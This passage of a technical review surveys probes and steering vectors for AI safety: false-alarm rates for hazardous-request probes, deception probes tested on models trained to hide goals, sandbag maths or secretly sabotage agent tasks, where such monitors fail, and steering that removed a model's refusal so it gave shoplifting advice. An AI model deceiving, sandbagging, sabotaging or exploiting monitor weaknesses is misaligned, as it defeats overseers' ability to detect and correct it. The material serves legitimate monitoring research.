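A low overall false positive rate can also hide false alarms concentrated in one field. If a small branch of virology accounts for 1,000 out of a million ordinary conversations, a probe that flags all of them has a false positive rate of only about 0.1%, even though virologists in that branch can't use the model.

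Something similar happened on a larger scale with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the safeguards at first blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic then rewrote the rules for its classifiers. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this reduced such interventions by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Constantin notes that virology and toxicology remained restricted. These figures describe the safeguards as a whole, not a probe, but they show that detecting a field is much easier than separating the hazardous questions within it from the harmless ones.

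Cybersecurity involves the same trade-off. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that a new classifier for cyberattacks flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. In September 2026, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reported that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session after a later update.

A probe trained on a whole field may still detect a rare topic within it, because a request about an obscure agent shares many features with requests about well-known ones. In an encouraging sign of such transfer, He et al. found that probes trained only on English conversations had an AUROC of 0.997 on other languages, so the probes weren't simply matching English words. However, the harmless examples in this test were general chats, which are easier to tell apart from hazardous requests. Separating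 dangerous from legitimate work on the obscure agent requires finer distinctions, like those between branches of medicine, which became harder to detect in small models after token filtering.

Because He and colleagues based their training examples on rules, researchers could test this directly by leaving out every example based on one rule, training the probe on the rest, and measuring recall on the missing topic. They could repeat the test for topics that appear more or less often in pretraining text, using harmless questions from the same speciality each time.

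Such a test would need many examples. If a probe catches 27 of 30 dangerous requests, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 74% to 97%. If none of n harmless examples triggers the probe, the 95% upper limit on its false positive rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 harmless conversations on the same narrow topic, which may be hard to find.

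### One hazardous request in a million

Suppose one request in a million is hazardous, and a probe has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. For every million requests, it raises an average of 0.9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 1,100 is real.

The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9 in a million for half of the alarms to be real at the same recall. Raising the threshold enough to achieve this would probably lower recall too much. When Kramár and colleagues chose a stricter threshold for their preferred probe, its false alarm rate on ordinary short prompts fell from 0.7% to 0.2%, but the share of short attacks it missed rose from 8.6% to 16.7%.

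A costlier check on the flagged requests can remove most of the false alarms without running on all the traffic. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, caught 91.4% of short attacks. If it catches the same share of the hazardous requests that the probe flags, the true alarms fall from 0.9 to 0.82 per million. The number of false alarms depends on what kind of harmless requests the probe passes on:

| System | Requests the costlier check reads | True alarms per million | False alarms per million |
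|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 0 | 0.9 | 1,000 |
| Probe and Flash, if flagged requests resemble ordinary prompts | about 1,000 | 0.82 | 3 |
| Probe and Flash, if they resemble harmless security questions | about 1,000 | 0.82 | 141 |

The last row is more realistic because the harmless requests that a probe wrongly flags tend to be hard to classify. Flash wrongly flagged only 0.3% of ordinary short prompts but 14.1% of harmless security questions. At the higher rate, it would still remove about 86% of the probe's false alarms while reading only 0.1% of the traffic. People could plausibly review the remaining 141 cases per million, though almost all would still be harmless.

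The more compute-intensive check also lets developers lower the probe's threshold, so that the probe misses fewer hazardous requests. Out of every million requests, Anthropic's probe passes on about 55,000, and the full system refuses about 500. If one request in that million is hazardous, at least 499 of the refusals are mistakes. That many mistakes may be acceptable when the only consequence is a refused reply, but it would be far too many if each one led to an investigation of the user.

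Kramár and colleagues used a different rule: the probe classifies the clear cases, and only the uncertain ones go to Flash. With about 8% of prompts going to Flash, the combination had a lower overall error than either detector alone, although the confidence intervals were wide. Another combination showed the same pattern at about a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every prompt.

Developers might also wait for several alarms from the same account before acting. This is less effective when the same users repeatedly cause false alarms, and a toxicologist who triggers the probe once will probably trigger it again. If false alarms were independent and occurred on 0.1% of requests, only one in a million pairs of requests would produce two.

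Checks that run only on requests the probe flags cannot recover the ones it misses. If a probe has 90% recall for biological weapons in general but only 30% for one obscure method, even a perfect text classifier applied to the flagged requests will catch only 30% of requests about that method. Lowering the probe's threshold would help if the missed requests score just below it. If they score no higher than ordinary biology questions, the classifier would have to process most of the biology traffic to find them.

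## Probes for unusual kinds of deception

Verified cases of a model hiding a goal or deliberately failing a test are scarce, so researchers usually train deception probes on simple lies that a model tells on instruction, then test whether the probes also detect less common forms of deception. Success depends heavily on the training examples. When tested on a new kind of lie, some probes score honest answers as more deceptive than false ones, but a linear probe trained on better examples can pass the same test.

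### Training on paired instructions

Many recent deception probes follow a method from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), which *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends. Researchers take a simple factual statement, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth, and insert it as the model's reply in two conversations. The system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) tells the model to pretend to be an honest person in one conversation and a deceptive person in the other. Researchers then train a logistic regression to distinguish the two conversations using the model's activations on the reply.

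The replies contain the same words, so the probe can't rely on their vocabulary. The probe also excludes the last five tokens, which usually determine whether the statement is true, so in the blue whale example it uses activations only up to about "The blue whale is the". The conversations then differ only in how the instruction affects the model's processing of those words. To score a new reply, researchers average the probe's output over the reply's tokens.

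According to Natarajan and colleagues, the original probe had an AUROC above 0.96 on tests that included concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming. But when Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?*, they found that the published code set the alarm threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole replies. Correcting this lowered recall on a set of role-playing scenarios from 96% to 73.2%, at a nominal false positive rate of 1%.

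The probe also raises false alarms on fiction and harmless role-play. In one example from Natarajan and colleagues, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson, and a customer asks whether the company knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the probe flags the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat an honest answer as deceptive when the character would be expected to lie.

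### Matching the probe to the kind of lie

To find out what makes these probes work, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 of them on Gemma 2 9B. They varied the pair of instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance, the layer 2.7%, the statements 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

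They then used instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, forgery, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the probes on ten datasets. The original instruction pair had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single pair, which they chose on separate validation examples, reached 0.721. Picking the best of the 16 kinds for each dataset after seeing the results raised the mean to 0.797.

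The largest gain was on the part of MASK about known facts, where a pair about lying under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. The original probe was worse than guessing there, so reversing its scores would have given 0.626. On deliberate underperformance, a pair about concealment raised the AUROC from 0.518 to 0.657, which is still poor.

Linear probes trained on 80% of each dataset and tested on the remaining 20% did far better, reaching an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contained enough linear information to separate the honest and deceptive replies, so a nonlinear code can't explain the poor transfer. The instruction pairs had produced the wrong direction for the new cases. Some of the linear information may have been about wording or format rather than deception, since the training and test examples came from the same source.

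The 0.797 doesn't predict how well a probe would do on a new kind of deception, because it relies on picking the best probe after seeing the results. When Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half, the probe that did best on one half also did best on the other 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. They also wrote new test examples for each of the 16 kinds. The probe for the matching kind beat the original probe in 12 cases but was among the best three in only eight. Many probes gave similar scores to the same texts, so the 16 pairs probably produced fewer than 16 distinct directions.

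Using more varied instruction pairs didn't consistently help on other models. When Cooney and colleagues tried this on 31 models, median accuracy fell slightly. Accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on Qwen 3.5 27B. A team would therefore have to validate a targeted probe on its own model, which requires at least a few examples of the deception it wants to detect.

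### When a probe detects obedience

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that instruction-pair probes detect an intention to deceive. But the probes might detect something else that changes with the instruction, such as whether an answer follows instructions. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* by pairing a correct answer that breaks a formatting rule with a wrong answer that follows it. For example, the user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two replies are "(13)" and "[11]". Most earlier probes rated the wrong answer that followed the rule as more truthful.

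This can happen even if truth has its own direction. Suppose an activation's first number is 1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, and its second number is 3 for an obedient answer and −3 for a disobedient one. If every training conversation asks for a true statement, true answers are at (1, 3) and false ones at (−1, −3). The difference of means is (2, 6), so the probe gives most of its weight to obedience. It scores the true but disobedient answer "(13)", at (1, −3), as −16 and the false but obedient answer "[11]", at (−1, 3), as 16.

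The training set can be balanced by adding an equal number of conversations in which the model is told to answer wrongly. In these, true answers are at (1, −3) and false ones at (−1, 3). Over the whole training set, true answers average (1, 0) and false ones (−1, 0), so obedience cancels out. The new difference of means is (2, 0), which separates true from false answers in every case, using the same model and still a linear probe.

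Von Klinski and colleagues used this idea to train a new linear probe on simple statements about cities, Spanish vocabulary and chemical symbols, combined with questions that the model was told to answer wrongly. They then tested the probe on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The easier version of the test compared the characters' false answers with true answers from the ordinary assistant, so a probe could succeed by detecting the system prompt. The harder version placed both answers after the character's prompt. The table gives the AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones on Llama 3.3 70B.

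| Training examples | Character test, different prompts | Character test, same prompt | Formatting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and orders to answer wrongly (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| Facts only | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Paired instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Lies followed by "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |

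The perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising because the new training examples were meant to remove that shortcut. The result with the same prompt is stronger evidence because the training set contained none of these characters. On all three models, the new probe's AUROC was at least 0.9 on both versions of the character test. It was least accurate for fictional characters, such as a Party member from *1984*.

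Other shortcuts probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe trained with "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on the formatting test and on two similar tests for other shortcuts, but its AUROC was only 0.171 on the character test with the same prompt. In the study, a false answer counts as a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant would say. A model deep in character might not represent that answer as a lie, so the test measures how well the probe recovers the assistant's usual beliefs rather than how well it detects an intention to deceive.

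### Instructed and spontaneous deception

In practice, a model may deceive its users without being told to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared this spontaneous deception with instructed deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each system prompt described a scenario and a fact, and the user asked about the fact. For instructed deception, the prompt told the model to invent something false or leave out the truth. For spontaneous deception, the scenario only gave the model an incentive to deceive, and another language model judged whether it had.

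The two kinds of deception had related but different directions. The cosine similarity was 0.519 for invented answers and 0.435 for omissions, compared with about 0.011 by chance. Probes transferred better from spontaneous to instructed deception than the other way round:

| Training examples | AUROC on instructed deception | AUROC on spontaneous deception |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | 1.000 | 0.918 |
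| Spontaneous | 0.999 | 0.981 |

Training probes on instructed lies, the usual approach, therefore transfers less well than training them on spontaneous deception. The instructed probe's AUROC of 0.918 is still useful, but the probe did much worse at identifying the kind of deception. It correctly labelled only 16% of spontaneous inventions and 39% of spontaneous omissions, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three labels. It recognised almost all the honest replies.

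Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces than instructed deception, so a probe that detects the spontaneous kind also detects the instructed kind. The spontaneous examples also had noisier labels, which may have kept the probe from relying on features of one setting. Von Klinski and colleagues' results suggest another explanation, that a probe trained on instructed lies partly detects the instruction. Luikham's study covers one model and artificial scenarios, so it is unclear how far the asymmetry generalizes.

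A probe trained and tested on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of only 0.604 just before the model began its reply. The deception became easy to detect once the reply had started, so a monitor that reads only the user's request would miss most of the signal.

### Denying a hidden goal

Testing a probe on a model that lies about its own goals is harder, because researchers must know what the model believes. A model trained to deny a behaviour might produce the denial automatically, without representing it as false. Cooney and colleagues reviewed earlier models of this kind and found little evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

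They therefore fine-tuned 13 models from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Some of these models invented citations, some secretly assumed the user's gender, and others gave wrong answers to mathematics questions in English. Each model mentioned the hidden behaviour in its private reasoning but denied it in its visible reply. The behaviour also carried over to new situations. For example, a model that had assumed the user was a woman used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French.

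The instruction-pair probe had a median accuracy of 0.85 on lies that the original models told when prompted, but 0.52 on the new models' denials. These figures weight lies and honest answers equally, so guessing would score 0.5. A second probe read the activation where the model answered "Did you lie?", and its accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

Part of this fall came from the alarm threshold. Both probes still had a median AUROC of 0.75, but Cooney and colleagues had set the threshold using ordinary requests, and it did not suit conversations about hidden goals.

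The researchers could also separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the type of lie for one hidden behaviour, the secret assumption about gender. They gave an ordinary model the same secret in its system prompt and instructed it to deny knowing the user's gender. The instruction-pair probe still had an AUROC of only 0.68, so it did poorly on this type of lie even without fine-tuning. The second probe reached at least 0.90, which suggests that fine-tuning had caused its drop.

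### A larger and more varied training set

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results on seven of the same hidden behaviours. In October 2026 they released FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), a collection of 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. The families differ in subject or format, and include question answering, deception games, long conversations and false reports about the results of software tools.

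The training labels cover "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes are false. In nearly all the transcripts, the preceding text or common knowledge shows that the statement is false. About three-quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets, with an added question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply. The model can therefore lie and admit it, lie and deny it, or falsely confess after telling the truth. This variety makes it harder for a probe to succeed by detecting only the original answer or only the word "yes".

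The researchers trained four types of probe on six layers of each model:

- The linear probe scores one token at each layer and averages the results.
- The small neural network has the same inputs but can learn a nonlinear boundary.
- The covariance probe reads every token of the last exchange and measures how the activations vary together.
- The transformer probe also reads every token and learns which tokens and layers to combine.

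For a model with 27 billion parameters, the linear probe has about 31,000 parameters and the others have between 4 million and 8 million.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes on AI agents from SHADE-Arena, a benchmark for detecting sabotage. In half of the runs, the agent had instructions to work secretly on a second task the user had not asked for. After each action, the monitor added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". The strongest probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor, which read the agent's actions but not its private reasoning. On a second benchmark, BashArena, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976.

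A probe could not reach an AUROC of 0.987 by detecting only that the agent had secret instructions. The negative examples included harmless steps from before the agent began the sabotage, when it already had those instructions. On the largest Qwen model, these steps made up about 35% of the negatives. A detector that responded only to the instructions would score these steps the same as the sabotage steps and the other 65% lower, for an AUROC of about 0.83. Because the agent was instructed to sabotage, the result doesn't show how well the probes would detect an agent that turned to sabotage on its own.

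The transformer probe had an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 on the hidden goals for five of eight models. The highest figure came from a model that recommends a fictional company, Bird Labs, when the system prompt describes the user as a business customer. The model has no such goal with another customer type. It denies having the goal in both cases, but the denial is a lie only when the user is a business customer. At a threshold with a 2% false positive rate on other honest answers, the probe flagged 94% of the lies and 2% of the true denials. Since the denials are so similar, the probe must have been using information about the model's goal rather than just the wording.

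The probes failed on the model that deliberately answered mathematics questions wrongly. The transformer probe had an AUROC of 0.63 and caught only 5% of the lies at a 2% false positive rate. When the conversation first included an example of the model getting a question wrong on purpose, the AUROC rose to 0.93. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent its hidden goal when someone asks about it without that context. If so, an auditor would need to prompt the behaviour before asking about it, because a better probe would not solve the problem.

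### More data or a more flexible probe

The cleanest comparison is between the linear probe and the small neural network, because the other two probes have access to more tokens.

| Test (AUROC) | Linear | Small neural network | Covariance | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden goals, median of eight models | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Secretly assumes the user is a woman | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
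| Secretly assumes the user is a man | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Deliberately wrong mathematics | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Sabotage by the Kimi K3 agent | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

On hidden goals, using a nonlinear probe made little difference overall, and the linear probe was the best of the four for one of the gender secrets. All four failed on the mathematics goal. If the model had represented that goal in a simple nonlinear form, we would expect at least one of the more flexible probes to do clearly better, but it may have used a form that none of them could learn.

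Sabotage by Kimi K3 is the clearest exception. On the other large models, the AUROCs of the four probes were within 0.05 of one another. The two probes with access to every token did best on Kimi K3, so part of their advantage may come from that access rather than from nonlinearity. The small neural network also beat the linear probe on Kimi K3, but only with a very large training set. Expanding the training data from 39,000 to about 153,000 transcripts raised the network's AUROC by 0.175 and the linear probe's by 0.007.

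On the other two large models, the same expansion raised every probe's AUROC by 0.010 or less. Most of the gain came at smaller sizes, though it may still have been growing at the largest. With the total fixed at 39,000 transcripts, going from 14 families to all 28 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005. This effect may be small because 19 of the families share the same basic format, an existing example followed by a question about honesty.

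The contrast with Cooney and colleagues' results is therefore smaller than it first appeared, and training data explains only part of it. When Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the methods on similar questions, the transformer probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, while Cooney and colleagues' better probe scored 0.75. Single-layer linear probes trained on FIBS scored between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. At the best layer, the type of probe accounts for 0.09 of the 0.19 gap. The remaining 0.11 or so could come from the training data, but the studies also differed in their test questions and in where the probes read the activations.

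In that comparison, the probes ran on the denial itself, with no added question. When the researchers added "Did you respond truthfully?" and averaged the linear probe's scores over six layers, the linear and transformer probes performed almost equally well. With the question added, the probability the model assigned to admitting the lie was also a strong baseline, as in Tillman and Mossing's tests of added questions. Its median AUROC was 0.91, the same as the transformer probe's, even though the model's visible answers were denials.

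Flexible probes did have an advantage at a fixed alarm threshold in one test. Some models developed in China make false statements about politically sensitive subjects, and all four probes ranked these statements above truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. The linear probe's direction was therefore good, but its threshold, which was set on FIBS, did not transfer, and it caught only 17% of Kimi K3's false answers. With thresholds also set on FIBS, the small neural network caught 43%, and the covariance and transformer probes caught all of them without flagging any truthful answers.

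### False alarms and misleading truths

An AUROC of about 0.9 is not enough for routine monitoring of hidden goals. At a 2% false positive rate, the transformer probe caught a median of 40% of the lies. If one answer in 1,000 were a lie, the probe would raise about 50 false alarms for each lie it caught.

False alarms also add up over a long task. Honest runs with the largest Qwen agent lasted about 31 steps on SHADE-Arena and 78 on BashArena. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 27% of the SHADE-Arena runs and 54% of the BashArena runs would have at least one. In practice, false alarms probably cluster in certain runs, which would lower these percentages.

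The researchers had to use a more specific question on BashArena, "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?", because more general ones caused too many false alarms. A question this specific helps only if the developer already suspects that kind of misbehaviour. They also set the thresholds for sabotage on the test data itself, an advantage a monitor would not have in real use.

Changing the subject matter can also raise the false positive rate. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used linear probes to choose which of a model's replies to send to expensive reviewers. When the probe's training examples came from a different dataset, catching a high share of lies could make the false positive rate impractically high.

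Probes trained on FIBS are trained to detect statements that the model believes are false. A model can also deceive by leaving out an important fact or by saying something true but misleading, and FIBS doesn't label these as falsehoods. Such cases may be harder to detect. In Luikham's study, a probe trained on examples of spontaneous deception correctly identified 93% of inventions but only 77% of omissions.

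### No measure of pretraining frequency

None of these studies measured how often deception of any kind appears in pretraining text. The test cases are unusual because they differ from the probes' training examples, but forgery, bluffing and concealment are common subjects in fiction and news. The results therefore don't show that rarity in pretraining text caused the probes' failures, or that probes work for strategies that are rare in that text.

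The Bird Labs model is the closest test of a concept missing from pretraining. Bird Labs is a fictional company, so the model learned the goal of promoting it entirely from later training. The probe detected lies about that goal almost perfectly, even though FIBS contains nothing about the company. A probe for falsehoods can apparently work when the subject of the lie is new.

But like the false claims that Slocum and colleagues implanted, this goal was far from rare in the model's later training. Of the approximately 33,000 examples in that training (2,048 steps of 16 examples each), 70% were answers to questions about the kind of computer hardware that Bird Labs rents out. Lying was also a familiar concept for the model, and FIBS covers it in detail. A strategy that avoids false statements would be a harder test, because the probe would have no familiar lie to detect.

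## Which concepts can be steered

Steering requires more than probing, which can detect a lie without changing the model. A steering vector has to make later layers respond in the intended way without affecting other concepts. Researchers have tried steering with hundreds of concepts, and many common ones are difficult to steer, which makes it hard to tell how much rarity matters.

### Spillover onto neighbouring concepts

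Suppose a steering vector pushes an activation 10 units along one concept's direction, and a later layer reads a second concept by projecting the activation onto the second concept's direction. That reading changes by 10 times the cosine similarity between the two directions. The change is 8 at a similarity of 0.8, the average entanglement of the more common features in Li and colleagues' toy transformer, and 4.3 at 0.43, the lowest entanglement that geometry allows in that network.

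Engineers can cancel the spillover by removing the part of the vector that lies along the second concept's direction. This also removes part of the first concept, so they have to push further. For a cosine similarity of c, raising the first reading by 10 without changing the second takes a push of length

10 / √(1 − c²)

which is 11.1 at 0.43 and 16.7 at 0.8. A longer push can disturb other concepts more, and engineers can protect only the neighbours they know about. A probe can correct for overlap without this cost, because its weights don't alter the model.

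Researchers measure the total disturbance by comparing the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated text with and without steering. They usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and larger the more they differ.

### The best direction for each job

The direction that detects a concept best is usually not the one that steers it best. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, showed this with a series of directions

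w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where Δμ is the difference of means, Σ describes how activations vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, w largely avoids directions in which activations vary for reasons unrelated to the concept. When λ is large, that variation hardly matters and w points along the difference of means.

In the earlier example of lying and formal tone, the difference of means was (3, 1) and tone varied along (1, 1). If tone is the only source of variation, w points along (1, −1) when λ is close to zero. This direction makes a good probe because it ignores tone. When λ equals the variance due to tone, w points along (1, 0). As λ grows further, the direction of w approaches that of (3, 1), the vector that gives the average lie when added to the average honest statement.

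Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment on three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared all the directions at the same KL divergence on neutral sentences, so that no direction could score higher just by disturbing the model more. Probing worked best when λ was about equal to the average variance per dimension, with an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the difference of means. Steering worked best when λ was 10 to 316 times that average.

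For truthfulness, the best probe shifted the models towards true answers 21–64% as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, but Sadeghi and Becker attribute this largely to using different texts for probing and steering.

They also carried directions from one model to another with a linear map fitted on neutral text. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of their advantage over chance, and the transferred steering vectors kept 44–93% of their effect. A team with a good steering vector for one model would therefore have to test it again after transferring it to another model.

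### Predicting steerability from the output vocabulary

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes a way to estimate whether a steering vector will work before anyone tries it. A language model's last step turns the final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Billa applies this step to activations from earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens, and records how often the right answer already has the highest score. This share, called the layer's linear accessibility, can be measured without any training.

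The full linear accessibility profile has two more measurements for each layer. One is the accuracy of the logit lens after a small trained nonlinear network has corrected the activation. The other is how strongly small random changes at the layer affect the final output, since vectors are likely to have unpredictable effects in unstable layers. Billa uses the two accuracy scores to define three regimes:

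| Linear accessibility | Accuracy with nonlinear correction | Billa's interpretation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The layer does not yet represent the concept | No steering method works |
| Low | High | The concept is present in a nonlinear form | Difference of means fails, but other methods may work |
| High | High | The concept lines up with the output vocabulary | Difference of means works |

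To test the predictions, Billa wrote 25 families of prompts, each with two possible one-word answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia". For each family, Billa computed the difference in mean activations between prompts with one answer and prompts with the other. Billa then added this vector to the activations on prompts whose correct answer was not the target word, and measured how much the target word's probability rose. Across the 24 families with steering results, peak accessibility had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect in the five models tested. The table shows some of the families on Gemma-2-2B.

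| Possible answers | Peak linear accessibility | Largest rise in the target's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Europe / Asia | 0.411 | 0.198 |
| Metal / wood | 0.375 | 0.167 |
| Even / odd | 0.265 | 0.006 |
| Solid / liquid | 0.210 | 0.146 |
| Positive / negative | 0.131 | 0.019 |
| Dangerous / safe | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Natural / artificial | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Part of the correlation comes from families with almost no accessibility and almost no steering effect. Among families with accessibility above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B, though it stayed at 0.84 or higher on the other three models. The "even or odd" family was accessible but still hard to steer. When Billa ran its steering vector through the output step, more than 13,000 tokens scored higher than the target word. For "Europe or Asia", the target ranked third.

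The profile also helps engineers choose a layer. They often steer at the middle layer, but in Gemma-2-2B the five broader groups of prompts that Billa studied had no linear accessibility there. A vector from London to Paris had no effect there either, but at layer 22 of 26 it made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". For the same KL divergence on unrelated prompts, steering also had more effect on concepts with higher accessibility, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.65.

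Larger models appear to have more steerable concepts. Among Pythia models, the number of families with accessibility above 0.1 rose from 5 of 23 at 160 million parameters to 9 at 2.8 billion, and was still 9 at 6.9 billion. Billa calls these families steerable based on their accessibility scores, not on the steering results. The average steering effect rose less evenly, from 0.011 in the smallest model to 0.038 in the next one, and was 0.037 in the largest.

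### A score of zero does not mean nonlinear

Linear accessibility tests only the linear readout that the model uses to choose its next token. Suppose that readout distinguishes "dangerous" from "safe" by an activation's first number, while a middle layer stores danger in the second number. The logit lens would not detect danger at that layer, but a probe that reads the second number could classify it perfectly. Later layers could still copy the information into the first number.

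Billa reports that a trained linear probe was over 93% accurate at every layer, even where accessibility was zero. This may not show that the concepts were linear at those layers, because the classes may have been very uneven. In the geography prompts, for example, 56 had the steering target as their answer and 508 had something else. If the probe had to separate those two groups, always guessing "something else" would have been right 90% of the time.

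The tuned lens, a variant of the logit lens that applies a learned linear correction to each layer's activations before the output step, gives better evidence. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, the correction raised accuracy on geography from 0.260 to 0.698, so the plain logit lens had missed a lot of linearly available information. A gap between the linear and nonlinear measurements remained at earlier layers, which Billa takes as a sign of nonlinear encoding. But the tuned lens was trained on general web text, and a linear map trained on these concepts might have closed more of the gap.

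Billa's second regime is therefore better understood as one in which the concept is present but doesn't line up with the output vocabulary. A safety team that finds a score of zero should still try a linear probe.

A low score doesn't rule out steering a whole behaviour either. "Positive or negative" scored only 0.131, yet Sadeghi and Becker changed how positively models continued reviews. Billa also steered refusal in a small Llama model. Subtracting a difference of means at layer 13 led the model to give advice on shoplifting. Refusal has no single answer word, so Billa chose the layer by how well the vector separated harmful from harmless prompts. At layers 0 to 2, the vector separated 65–88% of the prompts correctly, but steering there did not help.

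### Consistent examples and the right strength

The thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* examines whether training examples can show when steering will be unreliable. It covers 36 assistant behaviours and personality traits in Llama 2 7B Chat. Each steering vector is the average difference in activations between paired examples with and without the behaviour. Steering was more reliable when the differences for individual pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the vector separated activations with the behaviour well from those without it. Seven ways of wording the training prompts produced different vectors, but these tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours.

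Both warning signs would appear if a concept had a weak representation. The earlier formula for few-example probes, with one positive and one negative example, gives the cosine similarity between a single pair's difference and the true direction. With 1,000 dimensions and σ = 1, halving the distance between the true averages (δ) from 10 to 5 lowers this similarity from 0.22 to 0.11 and also halves the separation between the classes.

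When a team has few examples, comparing each pair's difference with the average difference overstates how well the pairs agree, because each difference is part of that average. With three pairs that contain only noise, each difference will still have a cosine similarity of about 0.58 with the average. Comparing the differences with one another avoids this.

Even a good vector works only at suitable strengths. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, steered three small models towards 150 concepts at many strengths and had a language model judge 1.4 million replies. A reply counted as under-steered if it lacked the concept and over-steered if it no longer answered the prompt coherently. Only 11–23% of replies were successful, depending on the model and method. These averages include strengths far too low or too high, so the success rate at a well-chosen strength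 would be higher.

The success rate was lowest for formatting, such as capital letters or emojis (7–15%), and higher for concepts such as asking a clarifying question or adopting a persona (13–30%). Rarity probably doesn't explain the low rate for formatting, since capital letters are common in training text.

Fan and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the outcome from activations on the first few tokens of a steered reply. With difference-of-means steering, its macro-F1 was about 0.8 for concepts in its training data and 0.7 for 30 concepts held out of training. Macro-F1 weights the three outcomes equally, and a perfect classifier scores 1. The classifier detected over-steering most reliably but misclassified 20–37% of successes as under-steering. When they used the classifier to choose which strengths to try, they found a working strength about 98% as often as an exhaustive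 search did, while generating 11% as many tokens.

This could save a team time when it steers an unfamiliar concept. But the classifier needs an existing steering vector, so it can't help a team with too few examples to compute one.

### Steering compared with prompting

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering methods on 500 concepts, many of them narrow, using two Gemma models. For each concept, they used 144 training examples and chose the best of 14 steering strengths. A language model then rated the steered replies from 0 to 2 on the concept's presence, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

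| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| One direction trained for both detection and steering | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The difference of means and the linear probe detected concepts equally well, but the difference of means scored more than twice as high on steering. Both steered much less effectively than a written instruction. The trained direction steered better than either, which suggests that some failures came from how researchers chose the vector rather than from the model's representation. Stronger steering made every method's replies less relevant to the instruction, a side effect that the tests of single-word answers can't detect.

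Prompting also has the advantage that a developer can describe a rare concept in common words. But the instruction becomes part of the model's input. A developer who wants to see how a model behaves without test awareness can't simply tell it that it isn't being tested, because that statement might itself trigger test awareness. This is one reason developers use steering to study it.

### Awareness of being tested

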